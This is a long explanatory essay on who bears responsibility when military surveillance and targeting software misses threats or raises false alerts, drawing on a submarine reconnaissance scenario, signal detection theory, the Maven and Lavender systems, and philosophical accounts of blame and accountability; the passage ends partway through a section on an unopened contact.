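# Responsibility for missed and false alerts when machines flag contacts in military surveillance

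## How surveillance systems flag contacts, and what counts as responsibility

Armed forces watch the sea, land and air with radar, sonar, cameras and satellites, which produce more data than crews can look through. Software does much of the first sorting by tracking contacts and flagging those that seem to deserve a person's attention. A contact is anything that a sensor has detected and a crew or system is following, such as a vessel, a vehicle or a group of people. A false alert occurs when the software flags or escalates a harmless contact, and a missed alert occurs when it fails to flag a significant one or ranks it so low that people are unlikely to look at it. The software does not fire weapons itself, but people can die after either error, and it is often unclear who should be held responsible for the deaths.

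*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined submarine surveillance mission in waters where an attack is unlikely but possible. The paper comes from HENSOLDT, a German maker of military sensors, and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. The submarine's mast scans the whole horizon, and software draws a box around each vessel and adds a distance, a class and a confidence score. When three vessels appear, the software labels two of them civilian. It cannot classify the third, so it draws a red box around it and displays a warning that a wrong choice could harm either the submarine or civilians.

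To show that the scene is realistic, the white paper includes results for a photograph of a real whaling ship. The classifier, which uses the 20 most common classes in a database of warships, gives the photograph 28% for "training ship", a fairly civilian class, and 20% for "patrol boat", a military one. Heatmaps show that the rigging raised the civilian score and the harpoon raised the military one. In the story, the officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon, and orders the submarine to dive out of the boat's way.

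The scenario ends well because the classifier's scores are low and close together. This low confidence leads to the warning, the heatmaps and the officer's second look. The other two vessels are not mentioned again once they are labelled and described as "therefore posing no threat", although a civilian ship can still ram a submarine or carry people who mean to attack it.

In the reverse case, one of those two vessels is a hostile patrol boat, and the classifier rates it 90% likely to be a fishing boat. Its course would take it well clear of the submarine, so no collision rule applies. It sits at the bottom of the list while the officer studies the harpoon, and nothing on the screen gives anyone a reason to look at it. The boat then attacks, and four of the submarine's crew die.

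### From sensor to person

Between the mast and the officer lie six steps, and either kind of error can start at any of them.

Detection is the first step, and an object the detector misses never becomes a contact. Anneken and colleagues suggest training a neural network on public image collections such as the Singapore Maritime Dataset. The network may miss a vessel that sits low in the water or looks unlike anything in those images. On land, airborne cameras that cover several square kilometres show vehicles as specks, so the software finds them mainly by their motion. It may miss a truck that was already parked when the watch began.

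Tracking software joins separate detections into a path. When two boats cross, the software can swap their paths and attach one boat's suspicious history to the other. If it loses a boat behind a headland and detects it again later, it may record the boat as a new contact with no history.

The whaling boat caused trouble at the classification stage. This type of classifier can choose only among the classes its engineers gave it, and Anneken and colleagues suppose that theirs had not been trained on whaling boats. If the scores add up to 100%, as they ordinarily do in such models, the remaining 52% was spread over eighteen other kinds of ship. That is about the best result to hope for with an unfamiliar object, because low scores spread across many classes can trigger a warning. But classifiers also give high scores to unfamiliar objects, and then no warning appears.

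Next the software estimates how threatening the contact is. For the submarine it uses range, course and speed, together with the class assigned in the previous step, so an error in the class also affects the threat estimate. The software applies a collision rule if it classes a boat as a fishing boat, but predicts an attack if it classes the same boat on the same heading as a warship. In another of the white paper's scenarios, software at a military camp looks for movement inside restricted zones and departures from the usual pattern of life. It flags a group of people approaching the inner perimeter, with similar scores for "playing" and "running" and a somewhat lower one for "digging". Close-up cameras show that they are children playing. Unusual movement is only a proxy for danger, so a patient attacker who keeps to the normal traffic will score lower than the children did.

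Outdated records can also cause errors at this step. Anneken and colleagues warn that software which retrieves outside information will make inappropriate suggestions if that information is outdated, biased or wrong. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that outdated intelligence was among the failures behind the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). Even a clear new image helps correct an old database entry only if somebody compares the two.

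The system ranks the contacts and flags those whose score passes a threshold. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, observe that prioritisation influences which potential targets users see and focus on. The hostile patrol boat is missed at this stage because it ranks low, although anyone who scrolls down can still find it.

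Finally, the display determines how hard that scrolling is. The camp's map is grey so that the coloured tracks of suspicious movers stand out, but this also makes everything else less noticeable. An officer who sees "fishing boat, 90%" in small type has no heatmap to question or second label to compare.

Small losses add up across the six steps. If each step handled 98% of hostile vessels correctly, and failures were independent, only about 89% of those vessels would be handled correctly at every step. Real failures are rarely independent, because one odd-looking hull can cause errors at several steps. Still, the calculation is a reason for caution when a supplier quotes only the classifier's accuracy.

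### Advice that can kill

The submarine's software is a decision-support system, which informs or recommends while a person decides. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human input. The same machine can be either, depending on how the crew have configured it and what their orders allow. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, in which a human operator engages the target in manual mode and the system does so by itself in "auto-fire" mode.

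An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant will attack unless something prevents it. Blanchard and Bruun argue that the same mistake by decision-support software leads to harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it. They conclude that safety measures for this software must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its output.

This account explains false alerts well but missed alerts poorly. When an alert is missed, harm can follow without anyone acting on the system's output, because the officer simply continues the watch while the hostile crew attack. The officer also has little output to challenge, only one unremarkable label among others. A human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve any action before it is taken, protects the whaling boat from the submarine but doesn't protect the submarine from the patrol boat, because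 no action has been proposed for that person to approve.

A false alert can influence a decision to use force even when the software only gives advice. Intelligence software that never nominates a target still shapes what the people who nominate targets believe. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out that decision support software is not inherently a weapon, but its use can have a "cascading effect" on later decisions about force. They add that having a person in the loop does not guarantee the quality of that person's involvement.

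The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* relays an account that four unnamed sources gave to CNN of a near miss in which the fault lay with a chatbot rather than a contact classifier. During the 2026 conflict with Iran, an American analyst asked a chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The analyst did not notice the mistake and sent the finding up the chain of command in a report that looked like any other. Aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation. People did catch the error, as decision support is supposed to allow, but commanders had already been acting on it for some time. They might have doubted the finding earlier if the report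 had shown that it came from a chatbot.

### A system in use

The Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for combining intelligence and preparing targets, is in daily use, whereas the submarine's interface is a sketch. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to sort drone video. Terrill (2026) explains in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the government owns the platform and Palantir develops it; every Marine Corps command has had access since October 2026. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. In the same article, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran.

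Palantir's Maven system marks potential targets with yellow boxes and outlines friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. It also proposes which weapon to assign to each target. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson puts Maven's capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. Manson also describes an army targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little view of why the software had picked each target. That is one person's experience, and it gives no error rate. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters story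 published by Newsmax as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

The US Coast Guard plans to use Maven and to build Coastal Sentinel, a network that will join its existing sensors into one live map. The first phase is due to begin at San Diego in fiscal 2027. Harper (2026), in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*, quotes the service's promise that the network "cuts out the clutter" and "spots threats instantly". Clutter is whatever the software has ranked as unimportant, which could include a hostile boat that it ranked wrongly.

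### What "responsible" can mean

Palantir says that humans remain responsible, but it is not obvious what follows from that. The white paper is unclear in the same way. It treats accountability and liability as other terms for responsibility, calls the human user "ultimately responsible", and then assigns a further level of responsibility to the engineer who built the software to report its own uncertainty. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of the word in the 1960s, and the four deaths on the submarine show why these distinctions matter.

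One sense of responsibility is causing the harm. The hostile crew caused the deaths of the four sailors. In a weaker sense, so did everyone and everything that would have saved them by behaving differently. These include the classifier, the officer who did not scroll down, the engineers who chose the training images, and even the whaling boat, which held the officer's attention at the wrong moment, though nobody would blame the whaler. Causing a death is a matter of fact about how events are connected, and software can do it as well as people can.

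Blameworthiness means deserving moral blame for what happened. Philosophers usually attach two conditions to it, which go back to Aristotle's discussion of force and ignorance. The control condition requires that the person could have acted differently in a way that mattered. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what might come of it. Without "should have known", people could escape blame by deliberately staying ignorant.

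How much blame the officer deserves can change even when the officer's actions that night and the four deaths stay the same. If the display hid every contact below the threshold and offered no way to open it, the officer had no control over whether the boat got a second look. If the officer could open any contact but had 140 of them and no reason to pick this one, the officer had only limited control and did not know that this contact needed a second look. If a bulletin earlier that month had warned crews that the classifier confuses this class of patrol boat with trawlers, and the officer had left it unread, the officer still did not know but was responsible for not knowing, so some blame seems fair. Control and knowledge also come in degrees, so an officer at the end of a double watch may deserve less blame than a rested one.

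Accountability is the obligation to explain what happened and to face consequences, and it does not require a finding of blame. The submarine's captain may have been asleep while a good officer stood watch and the crew followed every procedure. The navy can still summon the captain to an inquiry and take away the command. Many navies would think this proper, because captains who expect to answer for everything aboard have a reason to check it all. The practice would be unjust if it amounted to a finding of guilt, and sailors sometimes feel that it does.

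Liability is a legal duty to accept punishment or pay compensation. It can fall on a party that did nothing wrong, as when a state owes money to the families of the dead whatever an inquiry finds. If the supplier knew about the trawler problem and kept quiet, it did something wrong, but a contract may still shield it from any claim.

A role also carries duties, which exist before anything has gone wrong. An officer of the watch has a duty to monitor all the contacts, including the unremarkable ones, and an engineer has a duty to test the classifier on vessels outside its training set. An officer who never looks below the top of the list breaks that duty even on nights when nobody dies. Roles help to settle what a person should have known, since the officer is expected to read the bulletin about trawlers and the cook is not.

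Blame would have been easier to place if the officer had attacked the whaling boat instead. The red box had drawn one officer's attention to one vessel, with a warning, a heatmap and a zoom control, so the officer could have had both control and knowledge. Nothing drew anyone's attention to the patrol boat. The people who might have made a difference had mostly made their choices months earlier, when they picked the training images, accepted the system into service or decided how many officers should stand a watch. They could have known that the software would miss some hostile vessels, but not that it would miss this one.

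## Why fewer missed threats mean more false alerts

The engineers who set the threshold for a submarine's detection software can estimate what share of hostile vessels it will miss, though they can't know in advance which ones. They can reduce that share by accepting more false alerts. Signal detection theory describes this tradeoff mathematically. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the early 1950s, largely out of wartime work on radar.

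In the theory, the software gives each contact a single score, which is higher when the contact looks more threatening. Hostile contacts tend to score high and harmless ones low, but the two groups overlap. A harmless whaler with a harpoon on its bow can score higher than a hostile patrol boat with fishing nets over its gun. If each group's scores form a bell curve, the threshold is a vertical line through both curves, and the software flags every contact to the right of it.

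A hostile contact to the right of the line is a hit, and one to the left is a missed alert. A harmless contact to the right is a false alert, and one to the left is a correct rejection. Moving the line to the left turns some missed alerts into hits, but because the curves overlap, it also turns some correct rejections into false alerts.

### One detector at two settings

Suppose a coastal station tracks 10,000 contacts in a month, 10 of them hostile. At a lenient setting, the software catches 90% of hostile contacts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. That gives 9 hits, 1 miss and about 200 false alerts, so only about 4% of the flags are right. Even a 2% error rate produces this many false alerts because harmless contacts outnumber hostile ones 999 to 1.

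The station's commander finds 200 false alerts too many and asks for a stricter setting that wrongly flags only 0.3% of harmless contacts. If both curves are normal and equally wide, the current line, which 2% of harmless contacts and 90% of hostile ones exceed, is 2.05 standard deviations above the harmless average and 1.28 below the hostile average. The two averages are therefore about 3.33 standard deviations apart, and this distance measures how good the detector is. The stricter line is 2.75 standard deviations above the harmless average and 0.59 below the hostile one, so about 72% of hostile contacts exceed it. The station now gets 30 false alerts and 2.8 misses in an average month, and about 19% of its flags are right.

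Each position of the line gives a different hit rate and false alert rate. A graph of the hit rate against the false alert rate is called the receiver operating characteristic, after the radar receivers for which engineers first drew it. The curve climbs steeply and then flattens. Moving from the strict to the lenient setting adds about 95 false alerts for each extra hostile contact caught. Catching 98% of hostile contacts would mean wrongly flagging 10% of harmless ones, or about 1,000 a month. Compared with the lenient setting, that would add about 1,000 false alerts for each extra hostile contact caught.

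Fewer misses mean more false alerts only as long as the detector stays the same, because a better detector has a different curve. With a sharper camera or better training images, the two groups of scores might move far enough apart for the software to catch 90% of threats while wrongly flagging only 0.3% of harmless contacts. The station would then have 1 miss and 30 false alerts, matching the lower count of each from the two old settings. A supplier that reports a rise in the hit rate from 72% to 90% may have improved the detector or may only have lowered the alert threshold. To tell which, a buyer needs the hit rate and the false-alert rate from both before and after the change.

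Overall accuracy cannot replace the two rates. The lenient setting classifies 98.0% of the 10,000 contacts correctly, and the strict setting 99.7%. Software that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly but miss all ten hostile contacts.

### How bad a miss has to be

The strict setting gives the station about 170 fewer false alerts but about 1.8 more misses, so it is better only if a miss is less than about 95 times as bad as a false alert.

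The same reasoning gives a rule for a single contact. Let p be the probability that the contact is hostile, C_miss the cost of missing a hostile contact and C_false the cost of flagging a harmless one. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Leaving the contact unflagged then has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

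p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 95 times as bad as a false alert, the software should flag any contact with more than a 1 in 96 chance of being hostile. If the two errors are equally bad, it should flag only contacts with more than a 1 in 2 chance.

This rule applies to the weakest contact that still gets a flag, not to the average flagged contact. At the lenient setting, about 4% of flagged contacts are hostile, but a few contacts with very high scores raise that average. The weakest flagged contact has only about a 1 in 277 chance of being hostile. The lenient setting is therefore exactly right only for someone who thinks a miss is about 275 times as bad as a false alert, and the strict setting only for someone who thinks it is about 27 times as bad. Anyone whose ratio is in between should want a threshold between the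 two settings.

The right threshold depends partly on what happens after a flag. On the submarine, a false alert takes up half a minute of an officer's attention, as long as the officer recognises the harpoon. If the crew fire on whatever the software flags, a false alert kills people, and the same detector should have a far higher threshold. The formula also assumes that correct decisions do no harm. If acting on a correct flag does harm, that harm has to be subtracted from C_miss, because the flag then prevents less harm on balance. If it does as much harm as a miss would, no probability is high enough to justify a flag. How to weigh these harms, and whether lives belong in such a calculation at all, are questions for moral theory.

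### When the base rate changes

The results for both settings are based on an assumed 10 hostile contacts in 10,000. The next table uses the same detector and settings and changes only the number of hostile contacts.

| Hostile contacts in 10,000 | Flags that are right, lenient setting | Flags that are right, strict setting | The strict setting is better if a miss is less than this many times as bad |
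|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 2% | about 950 |
| 10 | 4% | 19% | about 95 |
| 100 | 31% | 71% | about 9 |

The detector is equally good in every row. If a navy tests its software in an exercise where one contact in a hundred plays the enemy, most flags at the strict setting will be right. If it then uses the software on a quiet patrol, almost none of the flags will be right.

The cost rule concerns probabilities, so it doesn't change with the base rate, but the probability behind a given score does. When intelligence suggests an attack is coming, a middling score indicates a higher probability of a threat than it did the week before, so the cut-off score should be lower even if nobody has changed their mind about the costs. Software with a fixed cut-off won't make this adjustment unless someone builds it in.

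The mix of training images causes a related problem. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of hostile and harmless vessels because hostile ones are otherwise so scarce. Its probabilities will then suit a sea where half the vessels are hostile. The weakest contact flagged at the lenient setting would score about 78%, although the real chance that it is hostile is 1 in 277. An officer who reads 78% as a probability will badly overestimate the threat, and applying the cost rule to that number will produce bad advice.

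The base rate of hostile contacts is also usually not well known. Crews discover false alerts by checking what the software flags, but they learn about misses only when a hostile contact does something noticeable. A navy in peacetime may therefore record thousands of false alerts and hardly any misses, which will make the software look oversensitive whether or not it is.

### Whether setting the threshold is a moral judgement

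The cost rule needs a ratio between the harm of a missed threat and the harm of a false alert, and sensor data can't provide it. The philosopher Richard Rudner made a similar point about research in general in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner observed that people rightly demand much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

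In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended the argument to choices that scientists make long before they accept a hypothesis. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists had to decide whether borderline slides of rat liver showed tumours. Counting doubtful slides as tumours raises the risk of overstating the danger but lowers the risk of understating it. The choice affects every later calculation, including the final probability.

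Richard Jeffrey had already argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can avoid this problem because they need not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to people who know what is at stake. Jeffrey added that the same hypothesis may guide many decisions in which errors have very different consequences, so scientists have no single measure of how serious an error would be.

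The second point applies well to surveillance software, because its engineers cannot know whether a flag will lead to a second look or to a missile, and so are badly placed to choose a threshold for every mission. The submarine's display did roughly what Jeffrey recommends, since it showed how uncertain the whaler's classification was and left the decision to the officer.

But that display showed only three vessels. With 10,000 contacts, an officer working down a list ranked by probability will run out of time before reaching the end. The strict setting produces about 37 flags and the lenient one about 209. An officer with time to open only 37 contacts is in effect working at the strict setting, whatever cut-off the engineers chose, and will miss an average of 2.8 hostile contacts a month. Whoever decided how many officers stand watch has therefore in effect set the threshold, probably without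 thinking of it that way.

The order of the list involves a judgement too. A 3% chance of a missile boat may deserve a look before a 10% chance of a smuggler. Software that sorts by probability alone will put the smuggler first, which is reasonable only if missing one would be as bad as missing the other. Software that sorts by expected harm needs somebody to enter how bad each miss would be. Jeffrey could reply that the machine should leave the list unsorted, but nobody would buy such a machine.

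Douglas's argument applies even earlier, because somebody has to decide which past vessels count as "hostile" in the training data before the software can compute any probability. A ranking system therefore still involves moral choices, despite Jeffrey's reply. But his reply does support a better division of labour, in which engineers report well-calibrated probabilities and a commander who knows the mission chooses the cut-off and records it.

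### Lavender

The best-known dispute about a threshold concerns Lavender, a database that Israel's army used during the war in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, describes it as a scoring system. The officers say the software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The officers say the army then allowed them to act on the list without examining the intelligence behind it.

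The remaining 10% is the share of flags that were wrong. If that share held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Dividing the same mistakes by the civilian population, rather than by the number of people flagged, gives a false alert rate of around 0.2%, which sounds far better. Neither figure shows how many militants Lavender missed, because the staff sampled only people it had already selected.

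The 90% figure also applies only to the cut-off in force when the staff took the sample, and the army changed the cut-off. One senior officer told +972 Magazine that they were under constant pressure to find more targets, and that on days without enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The people added by a lower cut-off look less like known militants than those above the old one, so if the score was informative at all, more than 10% of the additions were probably mistakes. In Rehak and Woodcock's *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German outlet netzpolitik.org, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak says the army lowered the cut-off when it had hit its initial targets and still had jets ready. He and the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock rely partly on the journalist who wrote the +972 article, so the interview doesn't independently confirm the officer's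 account. If Rehak is right, the change is hard to justify by the cost rule, because a spare aircraft makes a strike cheaper for the air force but doesn't make a person more likely to be a militant or a wrongful death less bad.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that a low enough threshold could make a bombing campaign "effectively indiscriminate". Even a high threshold would not have removed every error. Some of the mistakes the officers described involved people who shared a name and nickname with a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. Such people can score as high as real militants. Other errors came from the definition of the target. A source who had worked with the data science team said the training data included civil defence workers under the label "Hamas operative", the kind of early choice Douglas had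 in mind.

Some of the officers defended the system. One trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that in wartime there is no time to build a case against every junior militant, so an army has to accept a margin of error. Both arguments would be stronger if a correct strike harmed only the militant. But two of the sources said that the army permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. The army denies this and, according to Fabian's *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*, maintains that its directives never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk.

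The army also rejects the description of Lavender. The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) prints the army's statement that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. In a longer account, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence. Under the army's rules, analysts can never treat a person as a target solely because that person is in the database. An analyst must examine the case independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

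The denial that any software made predictions is hard to reconcile with other evidence. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the army's data science and AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", the officer said, while insisting that people take the decisions. In a separate Washington Post investigation, *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024, republished by the NZ Herald), three people familiar with the systems also said that Lavender gave each person a score. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address or phone number could raise it.

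It is less certain how carefully people checked the results. The +972 article quotes an officer who spent 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to confirm that it was a man. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) concludes in a footnote that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. It cites the Post's investigation, which only partly supports these conclusions. According to the NZ Herald text, analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation from Lavender or its sister system for buildings, the Gospel. But at the start of the war the army began requiring only one piece of human-derived intelligence, instead of two, to confirm a Lavender prediction. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes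 attacked people without corroborating the prediction, and another source said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male.

The documentary *NAZA* (2026) revived the argument but did not settle it. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) counts 24 anonymous interviewees, but The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that they speak about many different subjects and that the film offers no independent verification. The film's co-director, Yuval Abraham, also wrote the original Lavender article. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, likewise cautions that reporting on the system is limited and hard to verify. It seems most plausible that the army did score people and that the checks ranged from hours of work to almost nothing, depending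 on the unit and the week, though how often they amounted to almost nothing is unknown.

The time analysts spent checking each name matters for judging the threshold as well as the checks. If they spent hours, a false alert would mostly have wasted working time, and a low threshold could be a sensible way to avoid missing militants. The same threshold would be indefensible if they spent 20 seconds, because a false alert could then lead to the deaths of a man and his family.

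## The view that the commander or operator is responsible

The United States and its NATO allies hold people responsible for whatever their software contributes. *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Lopez, 2020) describes the US Department of Defense's principles, which require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The first principle makes department personnel responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. NATO's 2021 AI strategy likewise requires "clear human responsibility". Neither text assigns responsibility to one particular person, and both allow engineers to be held responsible alongside officers.

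The white paper *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* goes further and calls the user "ultimately responsible", because the user can override the software or switch it off. It also calls for heatmaps and similar explanations, so that users understand the output well enough to take responsibility for acting on it. The claim therefore depends on the user having control and knowledge, much as blame does, and an officer may lack either.

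The American principles appear to still be in force, though the Pentagon now puts more weight on speed. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* summarises an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The article describes the principles as adopted policy, alongside a 2026 strategy that prioritises speed. Defense One (2026) reports that one section of the strategy is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In a passage quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, the strategy rejects ideologically tuned models and calls for models whose makers set no limits on lawful military use. Neither demand removes anyone's responsibility. But few people are working to put the principles into practice. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles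 to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of the department's 64 planned efforts were unfinished in April.

The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, quotes the rule that commanders "are responsible for the priorities, effects, and timing" in their area, whatever automated tool they use. The doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI, but it also describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The Pentagon thus expects to keep commanders fully responsible while giving them less control. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) similarly describes commanders as remaining "responsible and accountable",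 but in a passage about civil liberties rather than mistakes about targets.

A government can make someone accountable by decree. It cannot decree that the person deserves blame, so the official view needs arguments.

### Why responsibility might stay with command

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter from a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, Filler begins with the idea that software is an instrument and, like a rifle, has no intent to kill. On this view, the intent has always belonged to the people who authorise force, so a commander who acts on an algorithm's output without questioning it has done the same thing as one who orders fire on an unverified report.

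Comparing the software to a scout's report is better than comparing it to a rifle, because a rifle does not suggest whom to shoot. But a scout who reports carelessly takes some of the blame for what follows. Software can't, and the instrument argument doesn't settle who should take that share instead. It could be the commander who relied on the software or the engineer who built it badly, just as the maker is mainly at fault when a rifle fires with its safety catch on.

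The duties of command are supposed to fill this gap. Filler cites Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the US nuclear navy and told Congress in 1961 that a person who delegates responsibility still has it. Filler explains that a navy removes a captain who slept through a collision because the captain failed to build an organisation that acts responsibly without constant supervision. That is a better reason than the need to punish somebody. The captain trained the watch and wrote its standing orders, which, on a submarine with software that ranks contacts, include how far down the list an officer should look.

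Filler adds a duty to learn a tool's limits. Suppose software is trained in cities to treat certain behaviour as hostile, and an army then uses it in the countryside, where the same behaviour is ordinary farm life. The software works as designed, and the person who relied on its certification without asking whether the setting had changed is responsible for the failure. Filler thinks people should not use a system that nobody can reliably understand in the intended setting, and that a simpler, more predictable one may be the better choice. But Filler holds that a commander who rejects a more discriminating tool merely to avoid moral blame accepts avoidable deaths.

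A practical argument for naming one responsible person is that when ten people share a task, each can assume that somebody else has checked. Military Times quotes the Republican congressman Don Bacon as complaining at a 2025 hearing that the Pentagon has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". One bill in the U.S. Congress defines a "designated commander" for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Such an officer could improve staffing and training but might never see a contact. Deterrence works only on behaviour that the named person can change. Punishing a watch officer for missing a boat that the officer had no reason to examine mostly leads other officers to lower the alert threshold until nobody can blame them for a miss.

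In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) holds that people remain responsible, though she rejects the idea that a person in front of a screen makes AI safe. She gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles the launch better, but who are still responsible. Kahn expects militaries to write rules assigning responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems, as they already do for ships that run aground.

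The example shows that someone can have a duty to monitor a machine without steering it, but not that the pilot would deserve blame if the computer flew the jet into the sea. Most people would first look for a fault in the computer, and would consider blaming the pilot only if there had been a warning and time to react. A pilot also finds out within seconds that a launch has gone wrong, while an officer whose software has missed a boat may find out only when the boat attacks.

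### An approval after eight seconds

Imagine that a coastal station's software flags a fast, unlit boat heading for a naval anchorage and labels it "attack craft, 91%". The station's orders allow a helicopter to fire once the officer on watch approves. The officer looks at the flag for eight seconds and approves the attack. The helicopter kills all five people aboard, who were fishermen going home without lights because their generator had broken.

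If the night was quiet and the officer had a camera that could have shown the nets, the official view is right that the officer is responsible. The officer saw the flag, could have refused it and had time to check it, so the score of 91% does not excuse leaving the camera off.

The officer's responsibility is less obvious on a busy night, when there is little time to check each alert. *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (Ringquist and Thompson, 2026) mentions an American goal in 2025 of making 1,000 decisions an hour to select or dismiss targets. If twenty people split that work equally without pausing, each would have 72 seconds per decision. An officer with even less time can approve or dismiss an alert but can hardly examine the boat. Dismissing unchecked alerts isn't safe either, since the next boat without lights may be a real attacker.

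The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an officer a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly protect a complex system's reputation by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little control over. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a panel light led the operators to think it had closed, because the light showed only that the control system had sent the command to close it. Investigators also found faults in design and training, but much of the public blame fell on the operators.

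Record-keeping can make this worse. In the white paper's design for protecting a military camp, a new threat blinks until the officer clicks on it, and the software logs the click as proof that the officer noticed. After a wrongful death, an investigator would have a precise record of the click and perhaps nothing comparable about the person who had earlier halved the watch. Filler warns against confusing such a record with accountability, but also points out that machines can preserve much better evidence than human memory does. A log that included the number of flags per hour would help the officer by showing how little time there was to check each one.

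Filler accepts much of Elish's worry, including the danger that senior leaders plead ignorance while their juniors take the blame. But Filler argues that the commander chose to work at that speed. When people can no longer react in time, responsibility moves "upstream" to the rules of engagement, the limits on the system and the decision to authorise it. On this account, the official view still holds for the eight-second approval, but the commander, rather than the operator, is mainly to blame.

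This is fair if the commander chose the pace. A commander who demanded more approvals per hour to look efficient bears a large share of the responsibility for the five deaths. But an enemy or headquarters can also set the pace. The White House memorandum orders national security agencies to accelerate AI adoption and remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. A station commander whose superiors chose both the software and the staffing can still ask for more officers, or order the watch never to approve a strike on a boat that nobody has looked at through a camera. Failing to do so is a real fault, though a smaller one than setting the pace.

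The officer also keeps some responsibility. The helicopter crew takes an approval to mean that someone has checked the target. An officer who approves a target knowing that no real check took place gives the crew a false assurance, and tiredness or a long queue only partly excuses this.

### A contact nobody opened

The official view is harder to defend in the case of the hostile patrol boat at the bottom of the submarine's list. The white paper holds users responsible because they can override the machine, but that reason is weak here because the officer never opened the contact.

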